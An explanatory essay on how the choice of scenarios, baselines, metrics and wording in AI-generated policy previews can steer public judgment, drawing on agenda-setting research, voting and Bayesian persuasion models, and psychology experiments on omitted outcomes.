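# Who chooses the futures an AI shows the public, and how that choice steers values

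## What a consequence preview is and which choices shape it

A consequence preview shows people the simulated or forecast results of an option before they choose. Examples include a chart of what a proposed tax would do to household incomes and a flood map of a town with and without a new sea wall. Governments made such previews long before AI. In the Netherlands, for instance, official economists estimate the effects of party manifestos before elections. AI has made previews cheaper to produce and broader in scope, because software can draft scenarios in minutes and language models can simulate residents or voters whose behaviour older models reduced to a formula.

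The selector is the person, body or AI system that decides what a preview contains. Every preview has one because no preview can include every possible result, though the selector may not have thought carefully about what to include. The selection can push viewers towards one option even when every figure shown is accurate, in which case viewers cannot challenge the preview by pointing to a false number.

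### Where AI now produces previews

In strategic foresight, governments and companies plan by exploring several possible futures instead of assuming one. For the World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), the Forum and the OECD surveyed 167 foresight experts in 55 countries in mid-2025. Two-thirds used AI in their work, and 63 percent of those users applied it to developing scenarios. About half relied on off-the-shelf tools. The experts came from the organisers' networks and one other network, so the figures are probably too high for the field as a whole.

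Some policy simulators have public interfaces. PolicyEngine builds a microsimulation tool, which applies tax and benefit rules to each household in a large sample and adds up the results. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Advancing evidence-based policy with AI & tax-benefit microsimulation*, people within the British government and think tanks across the political spectrum use it. Planned additions include reform calculators for general use and an analysis of how Budgets affect each of the UK's 650 constituencies. In August 2025, *The Public Policy Preference Calculator (TriplePC)* introduced a second British simulator with a public interface, which estimates how welfare policies affect health as well as incomes.

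Simulated citizens are the newest kind of consequence preview. In *The Simulation Company*, its February 2026 funding announcement, Simile says it wants everyone to be able to "preview the effect before triggering the cause", and it lists testing policy changes among its customers' current uses. *Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives* (May 2026) presents a working system called Onelink-Community. An operator enters a policy idea, language models respond as residents, and the software writes a report that the operator can feed back in to revise the policy before any real rollout. The system simulates attitudes, so revising a policy this way improves what residents would think of it, which may differ from what it would do to them.

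*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) tested a third system with five emergency planners. A language model decides where each of 12,278 simulated people at a graduation ceremony tries to run and why, while a conventional physics-style engine moves them. Planners can change an announcement or block an exit during the simulation and watch the crowd react. *Before It Goes Public* (September 2026), from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, describes a more modest tool called Echo. Officers paste in a draft announcement, and AI personas drawn from focus-group transcripts respond. GovTech treats the responses as "hypotheses, not conclusions". In November, *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) used simulated adults with different skills to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy. Simulated citizens are still used mostly by officials and researchers, while the public gets the tax calculators.

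Researchers disagree about how closely the stand-ins resemble people. *Conditional Endorsement* cites earlier work in which agents built from interviews with 1,052 people reproduced those people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. A Pew Research Center study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith 2026), found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. These errors are a separate problem from selection, because someone would still have to decide what to ask the simulated citizens even if they were perfectly accurate.

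### The selector's choices

By the time a simulation's output reaches lawmakers, the decisions about which scenarios to run and which outcomes to measure are "largely invisible", as Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, put it. Suppose a city is considering a charge on cars that enter its centre. Its selector makes at least seven choices, roughly in this order, and each can tilt a judgment without a false figure:

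1. The question. "How do we cut traffic?" leads to the charge, and "How do we get people to work?" leads to buses.
2. The options. The same charge looks mild beside a total ban on cars and harsh beside a voluntary scheme.
3. The baseline, which is the "no change" future that serves as the comparison. If traffic would fall 5 percent anyway and falls 8 percent with the charge, the selector can report 8 percent against today or 3 points against the baseline.
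4. The scenarios, each of them one set of assumptions about the world under which the simulation runs. Leaving out a recession flatters any option that pays off only in good years.
5. The time horizon. Five years takes in most of the cost of a new tram line and little of the benefit.
6. The metrics, meaning the measured outcomes that the preview reports. Minutes saved per driver favours the charge, and cost per low-income driver counts against it.
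7. The wording and order of results. "One household in five loses" and "four in five do not lose" report the same number, and a hurried reader may see only whichever result comes first.

Current tools involve several of these choices. WhatIf offers planners a menu of severe weather, fire, chemical, shooter and explosive threats, and any other danger needs new parameters before anyone can preview it. In *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?*, Policy Atlas and Kanders (2026) identify scoping policy options as a job where AI could make a difference. Their tool, also called Policy Atlas, searches and summarises policy evidence from around the world, and 40 users at Britain's Department of Health and Social Care have taken part in its trials. An idea that nobody has studied would presumably be hard to find this way, however good it was.

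An example from Echo shows how the choice of persona can affect a preview's time horizon. GovTech's team gave Echo a sample announcement of a $2 billion top-up, over three years, to a scheme that co-funds wage increases for lower-paid workers. The persona of a small-business owner objected to cost and paperwork, while a "critical intellectual" persona asked what would change once the three years ended. An officer who had run only the business owner persona would have clarified the paperwork without being prompted to consider what happens after the funding ends.

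### A worked example

The numbers that follow are invented. A government must choose between policy A and policy B, and its analysts simulate each in a boom, steady conditions and an economic shock. They report two metrics: the change in average household income and the share of households that end up worse off.

| Scenario | A: income | A: worse off | B: income | B: worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
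| Boom | +6% | 10% | +3% | 15% |
| Steady | +3% | 20% | +2% | 18% |
| Shock | −4% | 45% | 0% | 22% |

Now suppose that the public sees only averages over the scenarios that the selector chose to include.

| Scenarios included | A: income | A: worse off | B: income | B: worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom and steady | +4.5% | 15% | +2.5% | 16.5% |
| Steady and shock | −0.5% | 32.5% | +1% | 20% |
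| All three | +1.7% | 25% | +1.7% | 18.3% |

Policy A is better on both metrics if the preview shows only the boom and steady scenarios, while policy B is better on both if it shows only steady and shock. When all three are shown, the policies tie on mean income and B has fewer losers. All the numbers in the second table are calculated correctly from the first.

Even a selector who shows everything makes a choice in the bottom row, because a plain average treats a shock as being as likely as a boom. Let *p* be the probability of a shock, and split the remainder evenly between boom and steady. Expected income growth is then 4.5 − 8.5*p* percent under A and 2.5 − 2.5*p* percent under B, so A is ahead as long as *p* is below one third. The expected share of households worse off is 15 + 30*p* percent under A and 16.5 + 5.5*p* percent under B, so A leaves fewer worse off only when *p* is below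 about 6 percent. For any *p* between about 6 and 33 percent, A gives the higher average income and B leaves fewer households worse off. Within that range, a better forecast of *p* would not settle the choice between A and B. Someone has to decide how much extra average income would justify leaving more households worse off, and a selector who reports only one of the two metrics has made that decision for the viewers.

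### Agenda-setting and nondecisions

Communication researchers call part of this influence agenda-setting, meaning influence over what people consider, as distinct from what they conclude about it. *Agenda-Setting Theory* (Weiss, 2009) summarises the 1972 study that gave the first solid evidence for the idea. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what they were most concerned about and what the government should concentrate on. The researchers also measured how much space, time and prominence the voters' newspapers, magazines and television news gave to each issue. The voters' ranking of the issues matched the media's almost perfectly. McCombs and Shaw wrote that readers learn from the amount of information in a story, and from its position, how much importance to attach to the issue.

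The mechanism is salience, which is how strongly something draws attention and so weighs in a judgment. McCombs and Shaw took the influence to run only from the media to the public, but two matching rankings cannot establish that, and later scholars argued that news organisations also follow their audiences. Weiss adds that people who distrust a source, or disagree with its priorities, are less likely to take their agenda from it. Viewers of a preview may be less able to resist its influence than newspaper readers, because they cannot check a preview of 2040 against the real 2040. A Chapel Hill voter who thought the networks were neglecting a local problem could go and look at it.

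Framing means presenting the same or equally true facts so that one aspect stands out. Weiss gives the example of an editor choosing between "Smith beats Jones" and "Jones loses to Smith". *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) traces how the study of agenda-setting moved closer to framing as its focus shifted from the salience of issues to the salience of their attributes. A preview's question and options make certain issues salient to viewers, and its metrics influence which attributes of an option they weigh.

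Political scientists have studied the same problem as a question of power. In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that power has a second face, which researchers miss if they study only the decisions that get made. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they called it nondecision-making, the practice of "limiting the scope of actual decision-making to 'safe' issues". A committee chair who decides which motions reach a vote, for example, can block a proposal without having to defeat it. In a preview, a proposal that nobody simulated has no chart or number, so it looks poorly thought out next to rivals that have both.

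It is less clear whether this counts as power in Bachrach and Baratz's sense. Their 1963 article uses the word only for cases where one party gets another to comply by threatening a sanction, and a selector threatens nobody. Influence, which involves no sanctions, would be the natural label, but they classify manipulation as force because they think a manipulated person no longer has a choice.

*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that the concept of a nondecision does not distinguish covert control from a general bias in the system. This distinction matters for previews. Suppose one selector deletes the shock scenario because it shows policy A failing, while another includes only the boom and steady scenarios because the template has two columns. The public sees the same screen in both cases, but the second selector did not set out to steer anyone and is the only one likely to fix the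 problem when a colleague mentions it.

Many selectors fall somewhere in between. Bachrach and Baratz describe a president who sends Congress only the bills it will probably pass. An analyst who simulates only what the minister will tolerate does much the same, perhaps without noticing. Others exclude options openly and on principle. *The Future is Coded* (Esposito and De Cremer, 2025) recommends that public bodies keep options that blatantly violate human rights out of their AI-assisted planning sessions, even in simulation. That may well be right, but it still limits the agenda, and someone has to decide which options to exclude.

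AI adds defaults that perhaps no one intended. Claudio Novelli, a researcher interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), described an "average persona effect", in which language models imitate typical behaviour well and outliers badly. Some foresight experts in the World Economic Forum survey similarly complained that AI draws on existing knowledge and struggles to look forward. If the same tendency holds when a model drafts scenarios, the shock scenario is the one it is most likely to leave out.

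### A technical task or an exercise of power

People hold two opposed views of the selector's job. The first is that it is a technical task that competent experts should do. The alternative to a carefully built preview is often no preview at all. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) recalls watching "four blokes from the same school" make British government policy overnight for announcement the next morning. Gilbert also describes the 2014 reform of the probation service, a £3.7 billion programme that the Ministry of Justice launched without a pilot. The number of reoffences per reoffender rose by 22 percent, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million. Gilbert blames such failures on questions that nobody asked, and it is an analyst's job to ask them.

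Experts also have standards for judging each other's selections. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) lists transparent assumptions, validated methods and the exploration of multiple futures among the principles of responsible foresight. An analyst who leaves out a plausible recession has done bad work by those standards, and establishing this doesn't require a vote. Experts don't have to work in secret either. *Knowledge Twins* (Mulgan, 2026) argues that every government programme rests on some model of its effects and that citizens expect to be able to examine the work behind it.

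The opposing view is that selection is an exercise of power and needs a mandate from the people it affects. Luo and colleagues argue that decisions about resources involve competing values, which a simulation can recast as technical questions. Authority then moves to the modelling team and whoever commissioned it, while legislators who cannot examine the model have to defer to their judgment. Luo and colleagues want affected communities to help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and do not accept consultation on finished results as a substitute. The probation reform also gives this view some support, since the ministry had a forecast of £10.4 billion in economic benefits and went ahead despite objections from probation staff.

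The invented example shows where the two views differ. Estimating the likelihood of a shock looks like a job for economists, but deciding how many losing households a point of average income is worth does not. A defender of expert selection can reply that analysts should report both metrics and let the public weigh them. That is a good but incomplete answer, because someone still chose those two metrics, and welfare policy assessments have often left out health.

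## What formal models say about choosing what others see

Since the 1970s, political scientists and economists have used mathematical models to work out how much power comes from choosing what other people vote on or what evidence they see. Most of these models were designed for legislatures, courts and advertisers, but they are also a good way to study a consequence preview whose figures are all accurate, because they don't require anyone to lie.

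### Choosing the order of votes

Suppose three councillors must choose between a congestion charge, more buses and a new tram line. The first prefers the charge, then buses, then the tram. The second prefers the tram, then the charge, then buses, and the third prefers buses, then the tram, then the charge. If they vote on two options at a time, the charge beats buses, buses beat the tram and the tram beats the charge, each by two votes to one. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each councillor's ranking is consistent.

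A chair who holds two votes can pick any winner by choosing the order:

| First vote | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| Buses beat tram | Charge beats buses | Charge |
| Tram beats charge | Buses beat tram | Buses |
| Charge beats buses | Tram beats charge | Tram |

The option that the chair holds back until the second vote always wins.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that this is close to a general rule when options differ in more than one respect, such as how much to spend and where to spend it. A chain of majority votes leads from any starting point to any other unless some option is unbeaten, which almost never happens in such cases. That proof covered voters who prefer whatever lies closest to their ideal. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal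 Voting Models*, extended it to much more general preferences.

A series of majority votes can end at a policy that every voter likes less than the starting one. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three voters and four policies, w, x, y and z. The group starts at z. A majority prefers y to z, another prefers x to y, and another prefers w to x, so three votes take the group to w, even though all three voters prefer z to w.

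A real chair would struggle to do this on a large scale. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that the chair must know every voter's preferences, control the order of votes and be able to hold as many rounds as needed. Voters must also be willing to switch to an option they only barely prefer. Moving a group away from the centre of opinion typically requires an impractically long series of votes, or one that swings wildly between extremes.

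McKelvey's result also assumes that people vote at each step without thinking about the next one. Voters who look ahead can limit a chair who has to announce the whole agenda in advance. But Ali and colleagues found that they lose this protection if the chair can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. In the last round, the chair proposes the policy they like best among those that a majority prefers to the current one. Everyone can foresee this, so the same reasoning applies one round earlier, and each extra round moves the outcome closer to the chair's favourite. With enough rounds the chair gets their favourite policy, as long as every other policy has some alternative that both the chair and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds when policies differ in three or more respects. A chair facing a simpler decision can therefore gain by bundling it with other issues,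 even ones that were already settled.

A selector who adjusts a preview after seeing how people react has some of the same flexibility, and simulated citizens make those reactions easy to collect. But the selector usually has less formal power than a chair, because people can still support an option the preview leaves out. The formal results about voting apply fully only if the ballot is limited to the options in the preview.

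### Choosing the fallback

Under British and American parliamentary procedure, the status quo normally enters the voting last. Feld and colleagues note that a chair bound by this rule can do no better than make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer against the status quo. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) had worked out what a person making such an offer, whom they call the setter, would propose to get the largest possible budget.

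Suppose a voter wants the town to spend 50 on schools and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If the proposal fails, spending falls back to 20. Since that is 30 below the voter's ideal, the voter will accept anything up to 30 above it, or 80. If this is the median voter, the setter proposes 80 and wins, even though a majority would have chosen 50 over 80 if anyone had offered it. In general, the highest acceptable proposal is twice the voter's ideal minus the fallback, so it would be 60 with a fallback of 40 and 100 with a fallback of zero.

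A bad fallback can therefore leave voters worse off even if it never takes effect. In Oregon, the legal fallback for a school budget depended on what the district had spent in 1916, which left many districts with a fallback of zero. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that these districts would approve larger budgets than otherwise similar ones. They also doubted that zero-base budgeting, a popular reform at the time in which a programme's funding starts from nothing at each review, would cut waste as intended. An agency whose service nobody wants to lose could use the threat of a zero budget to win a bigger one.

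Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, concedes that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Its most important assumption for previews is that the law sets the fallback and the setter cannot change it. A preview's baseline plays the same role in the viewer's decision, but the selector sets it.

This makes the viewer's position worse than the voter's. Suppose that spending would really fall to 20 if the proposal failed, but the preview shows a baseline of 10. A voter whose ideal is 50 would then accept anything up to 90. A proposal of 90 is 40 away from that ideal, while rejecting it would leave spending only 30 away. In the original model, the voter never accepts anything worse than the fallback. The baseline of 10 need not be false, because it is a forecast and may be the correct result of a pessimistic but defensible scenario.

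### Persuading a judge who knows the rules

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that allowing for the selector's motives protects people less than it seems to. In their model, a sender chooses what evidence to produce, and a receiver sees the evidence and then acts. The receiver is Bayesian, meaning they revise their beliefs exactly as the laws of probability require.

In their main example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to decide correctly and considers the two mistakes equally bad, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He chooses how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows how he investigates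 and why.

With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts 30 percent. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Evidence points to guilt | Evidence points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent (70) | 30 | 40 |

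When the evidence points to guilt, the chance that the defendant is guilty is one half, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent.

The judge makes no error of reasoning. Bayesian updating requires only that her beliefs average out to the 30 percent she started from, and they do, since she puts the probability of guilt at 50 percent in 60 cases and at zero in the other 40. The prosecutor has made as many cases as possible just reach her threshold for conviction. With the investigation, she decides 70 cases correctly (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), which is no better than if she had acquitted everyone.

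A ministry could do the same with a preview. Suppose 30 percent of its proposals are sound. It picks a scenario in which every sound proposal and three sevenths of the unsound ones perform well, runs every proposal through it and publishes all the results. A public that approves any proposal with at least an even chance of being sound would approve 60 percent of them. Someone checking whether the ministry had hidden any results would find none missing.

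The trick depends on the public having a threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow also analyse a lobbyist who commissions a study to influence a politician who can choose any policy on a continuous scale. The lobbyist does best with either a fully revealing study or no study, depending on how closely the lobbyist's preferred policy follows the facts. Real industry-funded studies often favour the industry, which doesn't fit this result. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be able to distort the findings afterwards, or that the real payoffs may differ from those in the example.

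### Why withheld results should give a selector away

The prosecutor has to report everything he finds. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied senders with more freedom, who must tell the truth "but not necessarily the whole truth", as Kamenica and Gentzkow summarise it. Such selective disclosure fails to mislead a sufficiently alert audience.

Suppose a selector who favours a policy has simulated it in a recession. The share of households left worse off is 0, 10, 20 or 30 percent. Viewers think these four results are equally likely, and they know the selector has the result. A selector who found 0 percent will show it. Viewers who see no figure will then infer that it was 10, 20 or 30, which average 20, so a selector who found 10 does better by showing it. That leaves 20 or 30, an average of 25, so a selector who found 20 shows it too. Only a selector who found 30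 has nothing to gain from showing the result, so viewers who see no recession figure conclude that it was 30. Economists call this process unraveling.

It would have protected viewers in the earlier invented example, where a preview of policies A and B showed only a boom and steady conditions. Viewers who knew that the analysts favoured A and had also simulated a shock would have guessed that A did badly in the shock.

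But unraveling requires viewers to notice the omission and know which way the selector leans, and the selector must be able to prove what the result was. Viewers must also have thought of the question. Those who have never considered a policy's effect on health will draw no conclusion from a preview that leaves health out.

Above all, viewers must know that the selector has the missing result. Research on audiences who do not know how much evidence a sender holds goes back to Ronald Dye's 1985 work. In the recession example, suppose viewers think there is only an even chance that the selector ran a recession at all. An honest selector who never ran one is also silent, so viewers cannot tell a withheld result from no result. Selectors who found 20 or 30 percent now both stay silent, and viewers who reason perfectly estimate the share at about 18 percent. Their estimates are right on average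 over many such previews, but when the true figure is 30 percent, they are about 12 points too low and cannot detect the error by reasoning more carefully.

### Runs that nobody else can count

Viewers of simulations will often be in this position. An extra run can cost almost nothing, and viewers cannot tell whether the selector did three or three thousand. Even clinical trials, which need patients and doctors, often go unreported. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) cites a finding that only about 41 percent of trials legally required to report results to the US regulator did so within the one-year limit.

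Dai and colleagues model a sender who first runs a public experiment and has to report it. The sender can then run more experiments in private and disclose only the useful ones. The disclosed results are always genuine, but the receiver doesn't know how many private experiments the sender could run.

In their example, the state of the world is either good or bad, and the receiver can take one of three actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. For a preview, these could be rejecting a policy, funding a pilot and adopting it in full. The receiver rejects the policy if the chance of the good state is below one third, funds a pilot if it is between one third and two thirds, and adopts the policy in full if it is above two thirds.

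Suppose the public experiment leaves the receiver thinking the state has a one-half chance of being good, which is enough for the sender to get a pilot. The sender can now run a second, decisive experiment in private. If the state is good, the sender discloses the proof and gets full adoption. If it is bad, the sender says nothing and hopes to keep the pilot. But a receiver who expects this will treat silence as bad news. If the receiver thinks it more likely than not that the sender could run the second experiment, silence lowers the receiver's estimate of the chance of the good state below one third, and the sender loses the pilot too.

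The sender would like to promise not to look any further, but cannot. If the odds start even, a sender who could make that promise would design a public experiment that left the receiver's belief at one third half of the time and at two thirds the other half. The sender's average payoff would be 2.5, compared with 1.5 for revealing the whole truth. Dai and colleagues prove that when the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many experiments were possible, the sender's payoff falls short of 2.5 by a definite amount in every equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour in which neither side would gain by changing course).

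The problem goes away if the receiver knows how many runs the sender can do. For example, if everyone knows that the sender had time for exactly five more, the sender can do five uninformative runs and publish them all, which proves that nothing is hidden. A complete public register of simulation runs might provide the same proof for previews.

However, only the sender is sure to gain from a known limit. With one, the sender gets the full 2.5 in every equilibrium, because the receiver trusts a public experiment that the sender designed. With no limit, there is an equilibrium in which the receiver assumes the worst about anything left unproved and the sender responds by revealing everything. That would be better for the receiver, but the model also allows other equilibria. So a rule against hidden runs leaves the prosecutor's kind of power intact, and may even make it more secure.

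The prosecutor gains nothing from hidden runs, because evidence of guilt already wins him a conviction and no true evidence could win him one after a finding that points to innocence. In some equilibrium he can still get convictions 60 percent of the time, whatever the judge suspects about further investigations. A referendum with only two answers is similar. Hidden runs damage a sender's credibility most when the public can respond by degrees, because a sender who has won a partial response is tempted to keep looking for evidence that would win a stronger one.

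Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, are more optimistic about what the sender can achieve. In their model all the experiments are private, including the first. A company wants customers to adopt a product that is equally likely to be good or bad, and they adopt only if the chance that it is good is at least three quarters. The company repeats the same test as often as it can and shows customers one result, a pass if it has one. Customers expect this and give a pass less weight, so the company compensates by choosing a harder test. If it can run the test twice on average (under one particular assumption about how the number varies), it chooses one that a good product always passes and a bad product passes a fifth of the time. With the repeats, the company can show a pass for one third of bad products. A product with a pass then has exactly a three-quarters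 chance of being good, and customers adopt two thirds of products, the same share as if the company had committed to a single public test.

The two papers agree about yes-or-no choices like this one. They differ over cases like the three-action example because they make different assumptions about what a receiver may believe after seeing something unexpected. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, a receiver who unexpectedly sees proof of the good state may still believe the worst, and fear of that response keeps the sender from running the secret experiment. Dai and colleagues require the receiver to accept proof. Their assumption seems closer to how people would treat a preview, since a public that saw a verified good result would be unlikely to take it as evidence of a bad one.

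### Viewers who take the display at face value

Everyone in the last three models thinks carefully about why they are being shown what they see. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) compares such sophisticated readers with naive ones, who learn from the facts they are shown but ignore how an algorithm chose them. The algorithm can show only a few facts about each case, all of them true.

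In one of their examples, with a number filled in, two figures describe each case. The first is 0 or 1, and the second is 0 or 9. The algorithm can show only one of them, and it shows the first if their sum is odd and the second if it is even. A sophisticated reader who knows the rule can always work out the hidden figure. For example, if the algorithm shows that the first figure is 0, the sum must be odd, so the second is 9. A naive reader guesses 4.5. The naive reader's average squared error under this rule is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm always showed the second figure. The gap grows without limit as larger numbers replace the 9.

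The designer in this model wants the reader to get the right answer, so the harm comes entirely from misjudging the audience. Showing more facts doesn't always help. In a simulation based on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, naive readers made smaller errors when an algorithm picked ten facts about each home than when they saw all 43 facts other than the price. The algorithm knew the right answer and could choose facts that led readers towards it. By the same logic, a selector with other aims could choose true facts that lead readers away from it.

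Selecting facts to show naive readers is computationally easy. A selector, well-meaning or not, can have software try each small set of facts, work out what the reader would conclude and keep the best set. Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best selection for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

Receivers are also vulnerable to wording. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds framing to the model of Bayesian persuasion. In this model, a phrase or slogan first shifts what the receiver believes, even if it gives no reason for the change, and the receiver then updates correctly from that new starting point.

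Even a small shift in the judge's starting belief does real harm. Suppose the wording of the charges makes her think that 40 percent of defendants are guilty when the true figure is still 30. The prosecutor can then choose an investigation that incriminates two thirds of the innocent and still persuades her to convict. She convicts about 77 defendants out of 100, of whom about 47 are innocent. She gets about 53 cases right, when she would have got 70 right by acquitting everyone. Without framing, a judge who reasons correctly can never do worse than she would with no evidence.

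Dütting and colleagues found that a sender does better by choosing wording and evidence together. If the rule for releasing evidence is fixed, a tiny mistake in predicting how people will interpret a phrase can abruptly change the sender's payoff. A sender who can adjust both can tolerate larger mistakes. They tested the combined approach on an invented advertising campaign for a clothing brand, using language models to write the slogans and estimate what customers would believe after reading them. They call their check of those estimates preliminary, so the experiment is better evidence that software can carry out this approach than that the slogans would work on people.

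### When a preview changes what people want

All of these models hold the receiver's values fixed. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume the sender cannot influence the receiver's payoffs. Dütting and colleagues treat framing as a change in beliefs. They cite experiments in which people played the same game differently depending on whether it was called the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game", apparently because the name changed what they expected of each other. But when the public uses a preview to decide how many more losing households to accept in exchange for higher average income, it is choosing values, and the preview may change those values in the process.

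The judge convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 50 percent likely, because she considers a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad. Suppose the prosecutor shows her accurate accounts of crimes committed by people whom courts wrongly acquitted, and she comes to see wrongful acquittal as the worse mistake. If her threshold falls to 40 percent, he can get 75 convictions out of 100. If it falls to 30, she convicts everyone without any investigation. Her beliefs about guilt have to average out to the true rate, which limits what he can achieve with evidence. Values have no such constraint, so a selector could push everyone's values in the same direction. It is also unclear whether the change leaves her worse off, because the answer depends on whether we judge by her old values or her new ones.

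The voting results hold up better. Circular majorities require only that voters' rankings stay the same during the votes. The setter model still works if the preview changes the voter's ideal, and the setter gains a second way to get a higher proposal accepted. The highest acceptable proposal is twice the ideal minus the fallback. With a fallback of 20, raising the ideal from 50 to 60 raises that limit from 80 to 100, while lowering the fallback by 10 raises it only to 90.

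The unraveling argument applies least well, because it requires everyone to agree on which results are bad news. Higher house prices please owners and worry tenants, so when a preview leaves out house prices, neither group can tell whether the omission hides bad news for them. Viewers who haven't decided whether they care about something can infer even less from its omission. The findings about hidden runs and naive readers still hold for the factual parts of a preview, such as how many households would lose money, however much people later decide that number matters.

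The models of persuasion can still apply if previews reveal people's values rather than create them. Someone who sees the figure and starts to care about the households that lose out may be discovering what they cared about all along. Their reaction can then count as one more unknown fact, about which they had a rough expectation beforehand, so the usual limits on persuasion apply. One test would be to show people the same results in different orders. Once they have seen everything, people who are discovering settled values should reach the same view whatever the order, while people whose values are still forming may be swayed by what they saw first.

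## Experiments on people: omitted outcomes, imagined events and units of measurement

Viewers' ability to protect themselves from a selective preview depends partly on how they treat the results it omits. A perfectly rational viewer gives missing results some weight and may assume the worst about them. Psychologists have been testing what real people do since the 1970s. Most of their tasks had nothing to do with policy, but many changed only one feature of a display at a time, so researchers can separate the effect of an omission from the effects of other changes, such as a different unit of measurement.

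### Causes missing from a diagram

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to work out how a system could fail, with related causes grouped into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used one for a car that will not start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Some saw the full tree, and others saw one without three of the named branches. The researchers warned all the students that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

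Someone who thinks the ignition system causes 14 failures in 100, but sees no ignition branch, should add those 14 to "all other problems". The table shows the average percentage of failures that people put under "all other problems", from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

| Who answered | Branches removed | With the full tree | Correct figure after removal | Actual figure after removal |
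|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 46.8 | 14.0 |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 61.1 | 22.7 |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 44.1 | 21.5 |

Students who could not see the starting, ignition and mischief branches should have moved 39 percentage points to "all other problems", but they moved about 6. Those who could not see the battery, fuel and engine branches should have moved 53 points, but they moved 15. Both groups gave the rest to the branches they could still see. In the first group, for example, the battery's share rose from 26 percent to 43 percent.

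The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as lay people to the missing branches. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics adjusted their estimates by about 40 percent of the correct amount, while students with the same branches missing adjusted theirs by 16 percent. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the shorter one, so the size of their advantage is very uncertain.

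A second study reproduced the results with lay people. It also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. If the same is true of previews, leaving some harms off a list would make a policy look safer overall, as well as drawing attention to the harms that remain.

The amount of detail mattered much less. People who saw only the name of a branch gave it about as much weight as people who saw all the faults within it. So a preview that named an outcome nobody had simulated, such as "effects on health: not modelled", might restore much of the weight the outcome would lose if it were left out. A general warning that there may be other effects would probably do little, since one did little for the students.

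### Why people miss what is missing

In 1988 Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found the same bias among hospitality managers judging problems in their own industry. When managers extended a shortened tree by thinking of further causes, they still underestimated the missing ones, but by less.

This fits an explanation based on availability, the tendency to judge something as common if examples come to mind easily. Unlike "ignition system", the label "all other problems" brings almost no specific faults to mind. The two main rival explanations are ambiguity and credibility. People may be unsure which branch a fault belongs to and file it under a visible one. They may also assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important, in which case a small figure for "all other problems" would be reasonable.

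Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the tree's cover story was, and separately observed which causes people thought of and how they sorted them. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it when a cause or category was unclear. Credibility explained none of the error. In most of the persuasion models described earlier, viewers always consider why the sender chose the evidence. Russo and Kolzow's participants had clear expectations about what a credible tree should contain, but those expectations did not cause their underestimates. In this they were more like Guo and Spiess's naive readers, who take a display at face value.

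Asking people to think of missing causes can also backfire. In one experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who had to list more causes gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who had to list fewer. Listing many causes was hard, and they apparently took this as a sign that there weren't many. In further experiments, people who knew little about the subject relied on how easy recall felt, while people who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled. At a public meeting about a preview, it might therefore be better to ask each person for two or three missing outcomes than for ten.

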